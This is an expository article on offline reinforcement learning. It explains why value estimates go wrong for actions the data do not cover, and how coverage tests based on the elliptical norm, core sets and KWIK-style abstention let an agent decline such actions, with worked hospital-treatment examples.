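# Abstaining under uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning: tests for uncovered actions and what they guarantee

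## Why does an agent trained on fixed data fail where the data are missing?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that bring in as much reward as possible. Most agents learn by trial and error. They act, observe the result and adjust. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a rule for acting from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, and collects no new data during training.

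The case for training an agent on fixed data is strongest where its mistakes would affect people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as examples. The people in these settings are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately, and an agent that experiments on them early in its training can do real harm. Hospitals already hold records of what doctors did and what happened next, but those records cover only the treatments doctors chose. If doctors seldom or never gave a treatment, the agent has to rely on an estimate based on little or no data, and ordinary training methods tend to favour such treatments. One safeguard is abstention, in which the agent tests whether the data cover an action and declines to take it if they don't.

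### Decisions, rewards and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. For example, a hospital might treat a patient over several days. Each morning the patient is in a state s, such as a set of vital signs and test results, and the doctor chooses an action a, the day's treatment. The reward r(s,a), here a number between 0 and 1, scores the day's outcome. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the patient will be in state s′ the next morning. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. If an old allergic reaction also affects them but the state omits it, the model is wrong.

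A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The behaviour policy is the one the doctors followed when they produced the dataset. The return is the total reward over an episode of H days, where H is the horizon. In problems with no fixed end, the return weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The effective horizon is then about 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. J(π) is the expected return of policy π.

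Two functions do most of the work. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Anyone who knew the Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest Q in every state. That function satisfies the Bellman equation:

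Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + the expected value, over the next state s′, of max over a′ of Qₕ₊₁(s′,a′)

With discounting, γ multiplies everything after the plus sign. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side and stores the result as the new estimate of the left-hand side. Training starts from the last day, when Q equals the reward, and works backwards to the first.

Offline, the agent estimates the unknown expectation from recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′). The reward and next state come from the records, but the maximum is taken over every action available in s′, including any that no doctor ever took there.

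### How one missing action spoils the estimate

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting problem extrapolation error, meaning that state-action pairs missing from the data get unrealistic values. If the agent keeps a table of Q-values, a missing pair keeps its random starting value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the maximum over actions may then select that pair just because its starting value happened to be high. A regression or neural network instead estimates the missing value by extending a pattern in the data. Suppose patients on 10, 20 and 30 milligrams of a drug had average outcomes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A straight line through those points gives 1.2 at 100 milligrams, which is more than the largest possible reward, and the dataset has no patients at that dose to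 correct the estimate.

An estimate made from little data may err in either direction. Taking the maximum favours the ones that err upwards. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give a one-step example that adapts easily to the hospital. Treatment A always earns 0.5. Treatments B and C earn 1 with probability one quarter and otherwise nothing. The hospital has 1,000 records:

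| Treatment | Records | Average reward in the records | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 920 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 79 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The one patient given C did well by chance. An agent that picks the treatment with the highest average in the data therefore gives C to everyone and earns an average reward of 0.25 per patient, half of what A would have earned.

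A real hospital has many rarely used treatments. If ten of them have each been given once, and each has a one-in-four chance of looking perfect by luck, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, about 94%. A bigger dataset doesn't solve the problem if some actions stay rare. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size from 500 upwards there is a problem of this kind in which the best action makes up at least 90% of the data distribution, but picking the action with the highest average still loses almost 0.3 in expectation.

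Why doesn't the error average out? Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss into parts that show it. Write r(a) for the true mean reward of an action and r̂(a) for its estimate. The loss is then the sum of:

- r̂(chosen) − r(chosen), which they call spurious correlation;
- r(best) − r̂(best), the intrinsic uncertainty;
- r̂(best) − r̂(chosen), the optimisation error, which is never positive for an agent that takes the highest estimate.

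In the table, these three terms are 0.75, 0 and −0.50, which add up to the loss of 0.25. For any action fixed in advance, the estimation error averages to zero over the datasets the hospital might have collected. This holds for the best action, because which action is best doesn't depend on the dataset. But the agent chooses its action using the same noisy estimates, so it tends to overestimate the value of the action it chooses.

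Suppose the doctor also has to choose on Monday between an operation and a drug, neither of which earns anything that day. The operation leads on Tuesday to the situation in the table, where the doctor can earn 0.5 at best. The drug leads to a state in which a well-documented treatment earns 0.7, so the drug is the right choice. But the backup assigns the operation a value of 1.0, the highest estimate for any treatment in Tuesday's situation. The agent therefore operates, gives treatment C, and earns 0.25 on average, 0.45 less than it would have earned with the drug. Thousands of records of the operation would not have helped, because they correctly show where the operation leads, and the error is in the estimated value of that situation.

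Recent work gives the same explanation. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors on weakly represented actions spread through Bellman backups. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving agents from offline to online training, also describes a feedback loop: an inflated value pushes the policy towards a bad action, and the policy's choice is then used to compute the next round of targets. An offline agent cannot correct the estimate by trying the action. An online agent can try it, see a poor result and lower the estimate, so its optimism can even help it explore.

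Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this can matter in practice by testing DDPG, an algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate Q, on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm, from the same data. The only difference was that one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other did far worse in every trial. In another test, an agent was trained on a million steps from a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

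Missing data may not fully explain runaway value estimates. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeated backups can diverge even with unlimited data and a linear model that can represent the true Q-function exactly. A runaway estimate is therefore a warning sign of thin data, but not proof of it.

### Features and the two linear assumptions

Counting records works for three treatments but fails in a hospital where hardly any two patients share the same vital signs, because nearly every count would be zero or one. The usual remedy is a feature map φ(s,a), which turns a state and action into a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length at most 1. The coordinates might encode age, blood pressure, dose and combinations of these. The agent then estimates Q as a weighted sum, φ(s,a)ᵀθ, and learns the d weights in θ.

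Features let records of one treatment inform the estimate for another, so a state-action pair that never occurs in the dataset may still be predictable if the data vary enough in the direction of its feature vector. The elliptical norm measures this variation. How reliable the prediction is depends on what is linear in the features, and the theory uses two different assumptions about this.

The linear MDP is the more demanding. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it by requiring both rewards and transitions to be linear in φ:

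r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′)

Here θₕ is an unknown vector for each step h, and μₕ(s′) an unknown vector for each step and each next state. Substituting both into the Bellman equation for a policy π gives

Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ(θₕ + the sum over s′ of μₕ(s′)V^π(s′))

so every policy's Q-function is linear in the features. The algebra never uses the fact that V^π is a correct value function. Put a badly wrong one in its place and the backup is still linear, which means that the agent can always fit its own training targets. A plain table is a special case, with one coordinate for each state-action pair.

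Linear realizability of every policy's Q-function requires that, for each policy π and step, there is some θ with Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ. Rewards and transitions need not be linear in the features. Every linear MDP satisfies this condition, but some problems that satisfy it are not linear MDPs. Suppose a doctor can operate today, for a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or wait, for nothing now and a reward of 1 tomorrow whatever anyone does tomorrow. Both options have a Q-value of 1 under every policy, so they can share one feature vector. But their immediate rewards are 1 and 0, and no function of a shared feature vector can produce both, so the problem is not a linear MDP with these features. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs Is as Easy as in Linear MDPs*, give a similar counterexample and show that the gap between the two assumptions comes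 from states where the choice of action barely affects the value.

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) reports a worst-case result by Wang and colleagues from 2021. Even when the data cover every feature direction, an offline agent that can rely only on linear realizability may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For ten features and ten daily steps, that is roughly ten million. Linear realizability does not guarantee that the backup of a slightly wrong estimate is linear, so the agent fits its target badly, feeds the result into the next fit, and the errors grow with each step. Real hospitals will not exactly satisfy either linear realizability or the stronger assumption that backups stay linear. The error that remains in the best linear fit is called misspecification.

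### Covering every policy, or one good one

Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the states and actions that a given policy π would visit. A common measure is the concentrability coefficient C^π, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. With the shares in the table as the data distribution, the policy "always give A" has a coefficient of 1/0.92, about 1.09, and "always give C" has a coefficient of 1,000.

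All-policy coverage requires a modest coefficient for every policy the agent might consider, and the hospital's data don't meet this condition. They easily meet single-policy coverage, which requires a modest coefficient for only one good policy. Medical records are unlikely to provide all-policy coverage, since doctors would have had to give every treatment, including the harmful ones, for every patient's condition. In some problems, no dataset can provide it. Jiang and Xie describe a problem in which each sequence of actions leads to its own state. With two treatments and twenty days there are more than a million sequences, and whatever the data, some policy has a coefficient at least as large as the number of sequences. In a linear MDP with d features, however, there is always a data distribution that keeps every policy's coefficient below d times the number of actions, though a hospital's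 records may not resemble that distribution.

When a guarantee requires the data to cover only one policy, it bounds the learned policy's suboptimality relative to that policy, called the comparator. Suboptimality is the comparator's expected return minus the learned policy's, J(comparator) − J(learned). Many theorems use the best possible policy as the comparator, but Jiang and Xie allow any policy. This keeps a guarantee useful when the best policy depends on a treatment the hospital never tried. It is also easy to read too much into such a guarantee, because low suboptimality relative to the doctors' usual practice doesn't establish how much better a different treatment might have been.

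### Ignore, penalise or refuse

The agent that picked the treatment with the highest average failed despite good coverage of treatment A, because it trusted an average of one record as much as an average of 920. The known guarantees for such a method require all-policy coverage, meaning data that cover every policy the agent could choose. The agent would therefore need good data on treatment C to learn to avoid it.

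By default, an agent ignores the gap and chooses treatment C. It can instead subtract a penalty from each estimate that grows as the data get scarcer, an approach known as pessimism. The agent can still choose C if its estimate remains the highest after the penalty. A third option is to bar any treatment with fewer than, say, 30 records. This rule excludes C however high its estimate, so the agent gives A. *SMAC* places most existing methods somewhere between these responses. They train the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, keep the policy from sampling certain actions when it forms backup targets, or lower the values of unfamiliar actions.

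Refusal can also apply to a whole policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises practitioners with poor coverage to abstain from deployment until they can collect more data. Refusing individual actions is less drastic, but every available action may fail the test. Someone must decide beforehand whether the agent then stops, hands over to an existing policy or, if it is treating a patient, calls a doctor. Penalties avoid this problem because a pessimistic agent can always take the action with the highest penalised score.

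## How can an agent test whether an action is covered by its data?

When patients differ too much for a count of records to be useful, the agent can test an action's features instead. The usual measure of how well the data determine a prediction comes from the error analysis of ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear function to noisy data.

### From regression error to a test

Suppose the dataset has n records, and record i consists of a feature vector φᵢ and a target yᵢ, such as the day's reward. Assume that yᵢ = φᵢᵀθ* + ηᵢ, where θ* is the true weight vector and ηᵢ is noise with mean zero. Ridge regression chooses the weights θ̂ that minimise the squared error on the records plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². The constant λ is positive and usually small, and it keeps the solution well defined when some directions have no data. The solution is

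θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, where Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sums run over the records. Λ is the data matrix, a d-by-d table that records how much data lie in each feature direction. Substituting the expression for yᵢ gives the prediction error for any feature vector φ, whether or not it occurs in the dataset:

φᵀθ̂ − φᵀθ* = φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ φᵢηᵢ − λφᵀΛ⁻¹θ*

The part with ηᵢ is noise from the records that carries over into the prediction. The part with λ is bias, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Both contain φᵀΛ⁻¹, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can take out a common factor. Write u(x) = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) for any vector x. Then

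|error at φ| ≤ u(φ) · [u(Σ φᵢηᵢ) + √λ‖θ*‖]

The factor u(φ) is the elliptical norm of the action's features. It uses the features in the dataset and none of the recorded rewards, so the agent can compute it before it has fitted anything. The bracket doesn't depend on φ, so one bound on it serves every action. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the bracket is no larger than

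β = R√(2 log(√(det Λ / λᵈ) / δ)) + √λ S

R measures the size of the noise and is 1/2 for noise confined to an interval of length 1. S is an upper bound on the length of θ*. β depends on the number of features, d, through det Λ. The square-root term is at most √(d log((1 + n/λ)/δ)), so β grows roughly with the square root of d. With this β, the prediction error is at most β·u(φ) for all feature vectors at once.

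A gate built on this bound allows an action if u(s,a) ≤ τ and refuses it otherwise, so the prediction for every allowed action has an error of at most βτ. How to set τ is a separate question. The derivation also assumes that the true values are linear in the features, so the error bound may not hold when they aren't.

The bound holds even if doctors change their habits after seeing how earlier patients fared, which makes the features in later medical records depend on the noise in earlier ones. It requires only that each noise term average zero given everything that came before it. In a problem with several days, the target on every day but the last includes an estimate of the next day's value. If the same records produced that estimate, its errors no longer behave like fresh noise. Proofs handle this by using a larger β or by setting aside separate records for each day. Each day then has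 its own data matrix, but the formula for u doesn't change.

The prediction at φ is a weighted sum of the recorded targets, with weight qᵢ = φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ on record i. When λ is negligible, u(φ)² is the sum of the squared weights. If three records point in the direction of φ, each gets a weight of 1/3 and the squares add up to 1/3. With 99 records, they add up to 1/99. Strehl and Littman explain in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a small norm of the weights means the agent can combine many recorded inputs to form the new one without giving any of them a large weight, so their noise mostly cancels.

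### A two-dimensional example

Take two features and λ = 1. The dataset has 99 records with features (1,0) and 3 with features (0,1), which gives

Λ = diag(1 + 99, 1 + 3) = diag(100, 4)

For a vector (x,y), u² is therefore x²/100 + y²/4. The table also gives the error bound β·u for rewards between 0 and 1, taking R = 1/2, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, which makes β about 2.73.

| Features | Elliptical norm u | Error bound β·u | Allowed at τ = 0.3? |
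|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.27 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.37 | no |
| (0.6, 0.8) | about 0.40 | 1.10 | no |

Only (1,0) passes. The bounds for the other two actions exceed the range of possible rewards, so they are uninformative. They are also pessimistic, since an average of three rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.29, well below the bound of 1.37. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every feature vector simultaneously. Its ranking of the actions is more useful than its size.

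For (0,1) to pass, the dataset would need 11 records in that direction instead of 3, since 1/√(1 + 10) is just over 0.3 and 1/√(1 + 11) is about 0.29. With those 11 records, (0.6, 0.8) would also pass, at about 0.24, whereas a test based on counts would reject it because the dataset would still have no record with those features. With the original 3 records, the vectors that pass form an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 0.6, longer in the direction with more data. The norm is named after this ellipse.

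Counting records is a special case of the elliptical gate. If every treatment has its own coordinate, as in a table, a treatment with N records has a norm of 1/√(λ + N). With λ = 1, the hospital's three treatments, with 920, 79 and 1 records, have norms of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.71. A rule that requires at least 30 records is an elliptical gate with τ of about 0.18. Gates can also use counts of similar records or an estimate of the data's density. These options matter when the features come from a neural network and the linear theory no longer applies directly.

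### Core sets

Most of the 102 records in the example are nearly redundant. A dataset of 22 records, 11 in each direction, gives Λ = diag(12, 12). Every vector of length 1 then has a norm of about 0.29 and passes at τ = 0.3. A core set is a small set of state-action pairs chosen so that their features suffice to bound the prediction error over the region they cover.

If someone knows the features of every state-action pair beforehand and can choose which pairs to sample, the choice is a classical problem in optimal experimental design. The aim is to divide a fixed number of samples among the pairs so that the largest elliptical norm over all pairs is as small as possible. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 gives the answer for λ = 0. With n samples in the best proportions, the largest squared norm is d/n, as long as the features span all d directions, and no other proportions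 do better. At most d(d+1)/2 different pairs are needed, or 55 pairs for ten features. (Whole samples can only approximate the ideal proportions.)

Yin, Hao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* that the computation needed to find such a design grows with the total number of state-action pairs, which rules it out for large problems. Some pairs may also be impossible to sample. They give the example of a simulated robot arm that moves objects around. If someone makes up the positions and angles, the objects will often overlap, and the simulator can't start from such a state.

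Their own method needs no list. The agent has a simulator that it can reset to any state it has already visited, and it builds the core set as it goes. Λ is now λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the core set, and the vectors that pass the test against this matrix form the good set. (Yin and colleagues compare the squared norm with their threshold, so their threshold is τ² in the notation used here.) The algorithm works as follows:

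1. At the initial state, test each action in turn and add it to the core set if its features fail the test against the pairs already there.
2. From each core pair, run the current policy in the simulator many times and average the discounted returns. A routine named ConfidentRollout does this. At every state it reaches after the starting pair, it tests the features of every available action, including actions the policy would not take.
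3. If any feature vector fails, ConfidentRollout stops and reports the uncovered pair. The algorithm adds that pair to the core set, throws away its value estimates and begins again from the initial policy.
4. If every run finishes, fit a linear Q-function to the averages by ridge regression, switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest fitted value, and return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

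The next policy takes the maximum over all actions, so a single untested action with an overestimated value can make it choose the wrong action. Testing only the actions that the current policy takes would require fewer tests but would miss this problem, which is the main danger.

Inside the good set, the error in the fitted values is bounded. Suppose the average return at every core pair is within ξ of the value that the best linear function gives it. The prediction for a feature vector in the good set is a weighted sum of those averages, and Yin and colleagues show that their errors contribute at most ξτ√m, where m is the number of core pairs. The ridge penalty adds at most τ√λ times a bound on the length of the weights. With τ = 1 and about 100 core pairs, the averages must therefore be roughly ten times as accurate as the predictions. An agent with a simulator can reach this accuracy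 by running more rollouts.

No such bound holds outside the good set, so the proof compares the real algorithm with a hypothetical one that receives the true Q-value whenever a feature vector falls outside the good set. The hypothetical algorithm has accurate values everywhere, so standard results for policy iteration apply to it. No rollout in the real algorithm's final pass encounters an uncovered action. The two algorithms therefore make the same choices, fit the same weights and produce policies of nearly equal value from the initial state.

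The resulting guarantee assumes only that every policy's Q-function is linearly realizable. To come within κ of the best possible value, the algorithm needs on the order of d³/(κ²(1−γ)⁸) simulator calls, ignoring logarithmic factors. The simulator lets the agent measure the full return of its current policy from each core pair, so the agent never has to build one estimate on top of another. This is how it avoids the exponential worst case that offline learning faces under the same assumption. The bound is polynomial but can still be very large, since the factor (1−γ)⁻⁸ alone is 10¹⁶ for γ = 0.99.

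*Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) extends the approach to problems where the policy must maximise reward while satisfying a constraint, such as a limit on expected harm. It too assumes a simulator that can return to states already visited.

### Why the core set stops growing

In step 3, the algorithm restarts whenever a rollout meets an uncovered pair. The restarts eventually stop, even in a problem with millions of states, because each new pair uses up part of a limited supply of unfamiliar directions.

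To see this, start with Λ₀ = λI and add feature vectors one at a time, so that Λₜ = Λₜ₋₁ + φₜφₜᵀ. Let uₜ be the elliptical norm of φₜ measured against Λₜ₋₁, just before the addition. A standard identity from linear algebra gives

det Λₜ = (1 + uₜ²) det Λₜ₋₁

An unfamiliar vector makes the determinant jump, and a familiar one hardly changes it. After n additions, the product of all the factors (1 + uₜ²) equals det Λₙ/λᵈ. But the determinant can only grow so fast. Each vector has length at most 1, so it adds at most 1 to the sum of the d eigenvalues. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and for a given sum the product is largest when they are all equal. So det Λₙ ≤ (λ + n/d)ᵈ, and

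(1 + u₁²)(1 + u₂²)···(1 + uₙ²) ≤ (1 + n/(dλ))ᵈ

Taking logarithms and using the fact that x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1 gives the elliptical potential lemma:

Σ min(1, uₜ²) ≤ 2d log(1 + n/(dλ))

For ten features, λ = 1 and 10,000 additions, the right-hand side is about 138, so the average squared norm is below 0.014. This holds for any order of the vectors, even if an adversary chose them. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea back at least to 1979 work by Lai and co-authors on regression with data that arrive in sequence.

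Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, prove a version of the lemma for the norms rather than their squares. They track each eigenvalue instead of the determinant, and show that for a fixed number of features the sum of the norms grows no faster than √(n log n). They also cite a one-dimensional construction that reaches this rate, so the dependence on n cannot be improved.

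The lemma has a counting form, which is the one that matters for a gate. Suppose that m of the vectors fail the test, with uₜ > τ. Now leave all the others out of the matrix. Removing data can only raise an elliptical norm, so the same m vectors still fail. Each of them multiplies the determinant by more than 1 + τ², and therefore

(1 + τ²)ᵐ < (1 + m/(dλ))ᵈ

The left-hand side grows exponentially in m and the right-hand side only polynomially, so m has an upper bound. The bound doesn't depend on how many vectors the agent tests or how many states the problem has. With two features, λ = 1 and τ = 0.3, it is 88 failures. An agent that starts with no records and tests only (1,0) and (0,1) gets 22 failures, 11 in each direction, so the bound can be a few times too high.

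Yin and colleagues use this argument, which they credit to Russo and Van Roy's work from 2013, to limit the size of the core set. In the present notation, their bound is

m ≤ (e/(e−1)) · ((1+τ²)/τ²) · d · [log(1 + 1/τ²) + log(1 + 1/λ)]

For d = 10, λ = 0.01 and τ = 1, this comes to 1.582 × 2 × 10 × (0.693 + 4.615), or about 168 pairs. Solving the preceding inequality numerically gives 99, so the formula is fairly loose. A stricter gate needs a much larger core set. At τ = 0.3, the formula gives about 1,360 pairs, which is still far fewer than the number of states in most problems of interest.

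### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

Learners that decline to predict predate this use of core sets. Strehl and Littman introduced the name KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", for learners that must judge whether their own predictions are accurate enough. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned the idea into a general framework. An adversary picks a sequence of inputs, and for each one the learner either gives a prediction or answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, all the predictions it gives over the sequence must be within ε of the truth. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the outcome for that input, possibly with noise. The total number of these answers must stay below a fixed bound.

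Li and colleagues explain the point of this with a small navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features. The weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know them. On its first trip, it takes the middle path and finds that stretches with features (1,1,1) cost 3 and one with features (1,0,0) costs 1. An ordinary regression might produce weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit these observations perfectly. It would then predict costs of 14, 13 and 14 for the top, middle and bottom paths, so the agent would take the middle path forever, even though the top path costs 12.

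A KWIK learner determines which costs follow from its data. The bottom path includes a stretch with features (0,1,1), which equals (1,1,1) minus (1,0,0). The stretch must therefore cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the bottom path costs 14. The top path has stretches with features (0,0,1), which no linear combination of the observed vectors can produce. Their cost is unknown, so the agent provisionally assumes it is zero, tries the top path and discovers the cheapest route. Without noise, such a learner outputs "I don't know" at most d times, where d is the number of features, because each time it then observes a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones.

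Noise makes the problem harder, since the learner needs repeated observations of a direction before the average is reliable. Strehl and Littman gave the first algorithm for this case. It splits a new input into parts lying in well-observed and poorly observed directions, and declines to predict if a norm computed from either part is too large. They bounded the number of refusals by a multiple of d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012; first presented at a conference in 2009) replaced the two norms with one by adding a ridge penalty, which reduced the dependence on d from d³ to roughly d.

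Their counting argument is even shorter than the one with determinants. The method uses λ = 1 and refuses to predict when the ordinary length of Λ⁻¹φ exceeds a threshold α. The trace of Λ⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) starts at d and stays positive. Each refusal adds a record that lowers the trace by at least α²/2, so there are fewer than 2d/α² refusals. This count relies only on algebra and holds for any sequence of inputs. The accuracy of the remaining predictions is less certain, because Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list the 2009 paper among several whose analyses overlooked how later inputs depend on earlier noise. The accuracy analysis also determines how small α must be, so the same doubt applies to the final bound.

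A learner that must never give a wrong answer may have to decline many times. Li and colleagues give the example of learning which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold for an outcome to occur. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must decline whenever it is unsure can need a number of refusals that grows like 2^(n/2). Linear functions are easier. Li and colleagues also left open how the framework should work when the true function is outside the class the learner considers, which is the normal situation with real data.

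### Why refusals need not stop when the data are fixed

Every bound on refusals above relies on the agent obtaining data in the direction that failed the test. ConfidentRollout returns the uncovered pair, and the algorithm adds it to the core set. A KWIK learner observes the outcome for the input it declined to predict. Strehl and Littman's agent actively seeks out unknown actions because it treats them as though they earned the largest possible return.

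A deployed offline agent runs the same test, but its Λ stays as it was at the end of data collection, so an action that fails today will fail by the same margin tomorrow. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that 1,000 patients arrive one after another and that the treatment in question has features (0,1) for each of them. If the hospital gave the treatment after each refusal and recorded the result, the norm would fall from 0.5 to below 0.3 after 8 more patients, and the refusals would end. With Λ fixed, the agent refuses all 1,000 times. The squared norms then add up to 250, compared with about 5.7 if the hospital had recorded the result for every patient. The elliptical potential lemma bounds only the smaller sum.

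Given only the records of the middle path in the navigation problem, the same agent would correctly rule out the bottom path because it has a higher cost. It would also refuse the top path on every trip, so each trip would cost 13 instead of 12. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the unknown stretches might have cost, which the agent cannot find out if it isn't allowed to experiment.

A weaker guarantee holds for a fixed dataset, because the squared norms of the recorded vectors, each measured against the final Λ, add up to at most d. (In the example, the sum is 99 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.74, just under 2.) At most d/τ² records can therefore fail the test, which for ten features and τ = 0.3 means 111 records, even in a dataset of a million. If new patients resemble the old ones and the agent does what the doctors did, it will seldom have to refuse. But the agent is usually trained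 to find a policy that differs from the doctors'. Such a policy may reach states that are rare in the records, and even in familiar states the gate has to test treatments that the doctors avoided.

Retraining on new records restores the counting bound only if those records include outcomes of the refused action. Suppose the agent refuses treatment C and calls a doctor, who gives treatment A. In a plain table, the new record strengthens the estimate for A, which already had 920 records, while C still has one. After a thousand such patients, the agent will still refuse C.

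## How is refusal built into planning?

The simplest way to use a gate is to train the agent as usual and check each action before the agent takes it. In the example of the operation and the drug, this fixes only part of the problem. Treatment C's one lucky record has already inflated the value of the operation, so the agent chooses to operate on Monday, and the gate allows it because the operation itself is well documented. On Tuesday the gate, which requires 30 records, bars treatment C, so the agent gives treatment A and earns 0.5. The drug would have led to 0.7.

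The remedy is to put the gate inside the Bellman backup, so that the maximum runs only over actions the agent will later be allowed to take:

Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + the expected value, over the next state s′, of max over allowed a′ of Qₕ₊₁(s′,a′)

The operation is now worth 0.5, so the agent chooses the drug. In some states the gate may refuse every action, and the formula doesn't specify what value the backup should use there. Designs differ in this value and in what their gates measure.

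### Filtering on the action alone

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning in the same paper that named extrapolation error. Its tabular version maximizes Q-values only over actions that the dataset contains for the next state. If the dataset consists of whole episodes, every nonterminal next state has at least one recorded action, so this maximum always exists when the update needs it.

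Their analysis shows that ordinary Q-learning on a fixed set of records learns the optimal values for a different problem, in which outcomes follow their recorded frequencies and every unrecorded action leads straight to a terminal state. The reward for taking such an action is its starting value in the agent's table, which may be high by chance. Batch-constrained Q-learning removes these actions, while the later designs keep them but give them a low reward.

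When every action always has the same result, a single record is enough to learn what it does. For such deterministic problems, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The guarantee doesn't extend to problems with chance outcomes. Treatment C has one record, so it passes, and the agent gives it to everyone as before.

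States and actions in robotics are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so the neural-network version, BCQ, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. For each state, the model proposes several actions, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ can range from copying the behaviour policy, with one proposal and no adjustment, to ordinary Q-learning, with unlimited proposals and adjustments. In tests on simulated robots, it was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every dataset, although plain imitation did better than BCQ on data from an expert.

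The gate could exclude treatment C, which has a probability of 0.1%, by requiring that doctors chose the action in at least 1% of the cases where the patient was in that state. But if the state is rare, an action can pass this test with only one record. Suppose that only one patient in a dataset of 10,000 records developed an unusual complication, received treatment D and recovered. The estimated probability of D in that state is 100%, so D passes any such threshold even though the only evidence for it is one lucky outcome.

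Rare states can also result from a series of fairly common actions. If doctors give a drug on 10% of days, whatever happened before, only one patient in 100,000 receives it five days in a row. Each of the five choices passes a 5% threshold, but the dataset may contain almost no data on what happens after all five.

### Filtering on state and action together

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, corrected this by testing how often the state and action occur together. They call their approach marginalized behaviour-supported learning. It first estimates the data density μ̂(s,a), which in a table is simply the pair's share of the records. The gate allows a pair if μ̂(s,a) ≥ b and refuses it otherwise. In the backup, a refused pair counts as having a value of zero:

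Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · the expected value, over s′, of max over a′ of ζ(s′,a′)Q(s′,a′)

Here ζ is 1 for an allowed pair and 0 for a refused one. The same filter applies when the agent finally picks its actions. Treatment D has a joint density of 1/10,000, which is below a threshold of ten records (b = 0.001), so the filter refuses it.

Zero is a cautious value only because Liu and colleagues assume that returns are never negative. If the hospital used rewards between −1 and 0, zero would be the best possible return, and the backup would favour treatments that the data doesn't cover. The hospital would first need to shift the rewards so that zero is the worst possible return.

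Liu and colleagues compared the filters on two small problems with known solutions, one lasting two steps and the other, a "combination lock" with two actions, lasting ten. For a range of dataset sizes, they ran each algorithm 100 times, with b set to ten divided by the number of samples, and counted how often it found the optimal policy. Batch-constrained Q-learning did badly on the lock, even with a threshold on action probability, because it relied on value estimates from rarely seen states. SPIBB, which follows the behaviour policy where data are scarce, did badly on the two-step problem because it had to estimate that policy from the same few records that made the values unreliable.

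On the two-step problem, the competing methods at first got worse as the dataset grew, because small datasets contain no rare events and larger ones contain just enough to produce misleading values. Only very large datasets contain enough rare events to correct those values. Both versions of the joint filter found the optimal policy in both problems when the data covered it. Liu and colleagues built these problems to expose the failure, so the results show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

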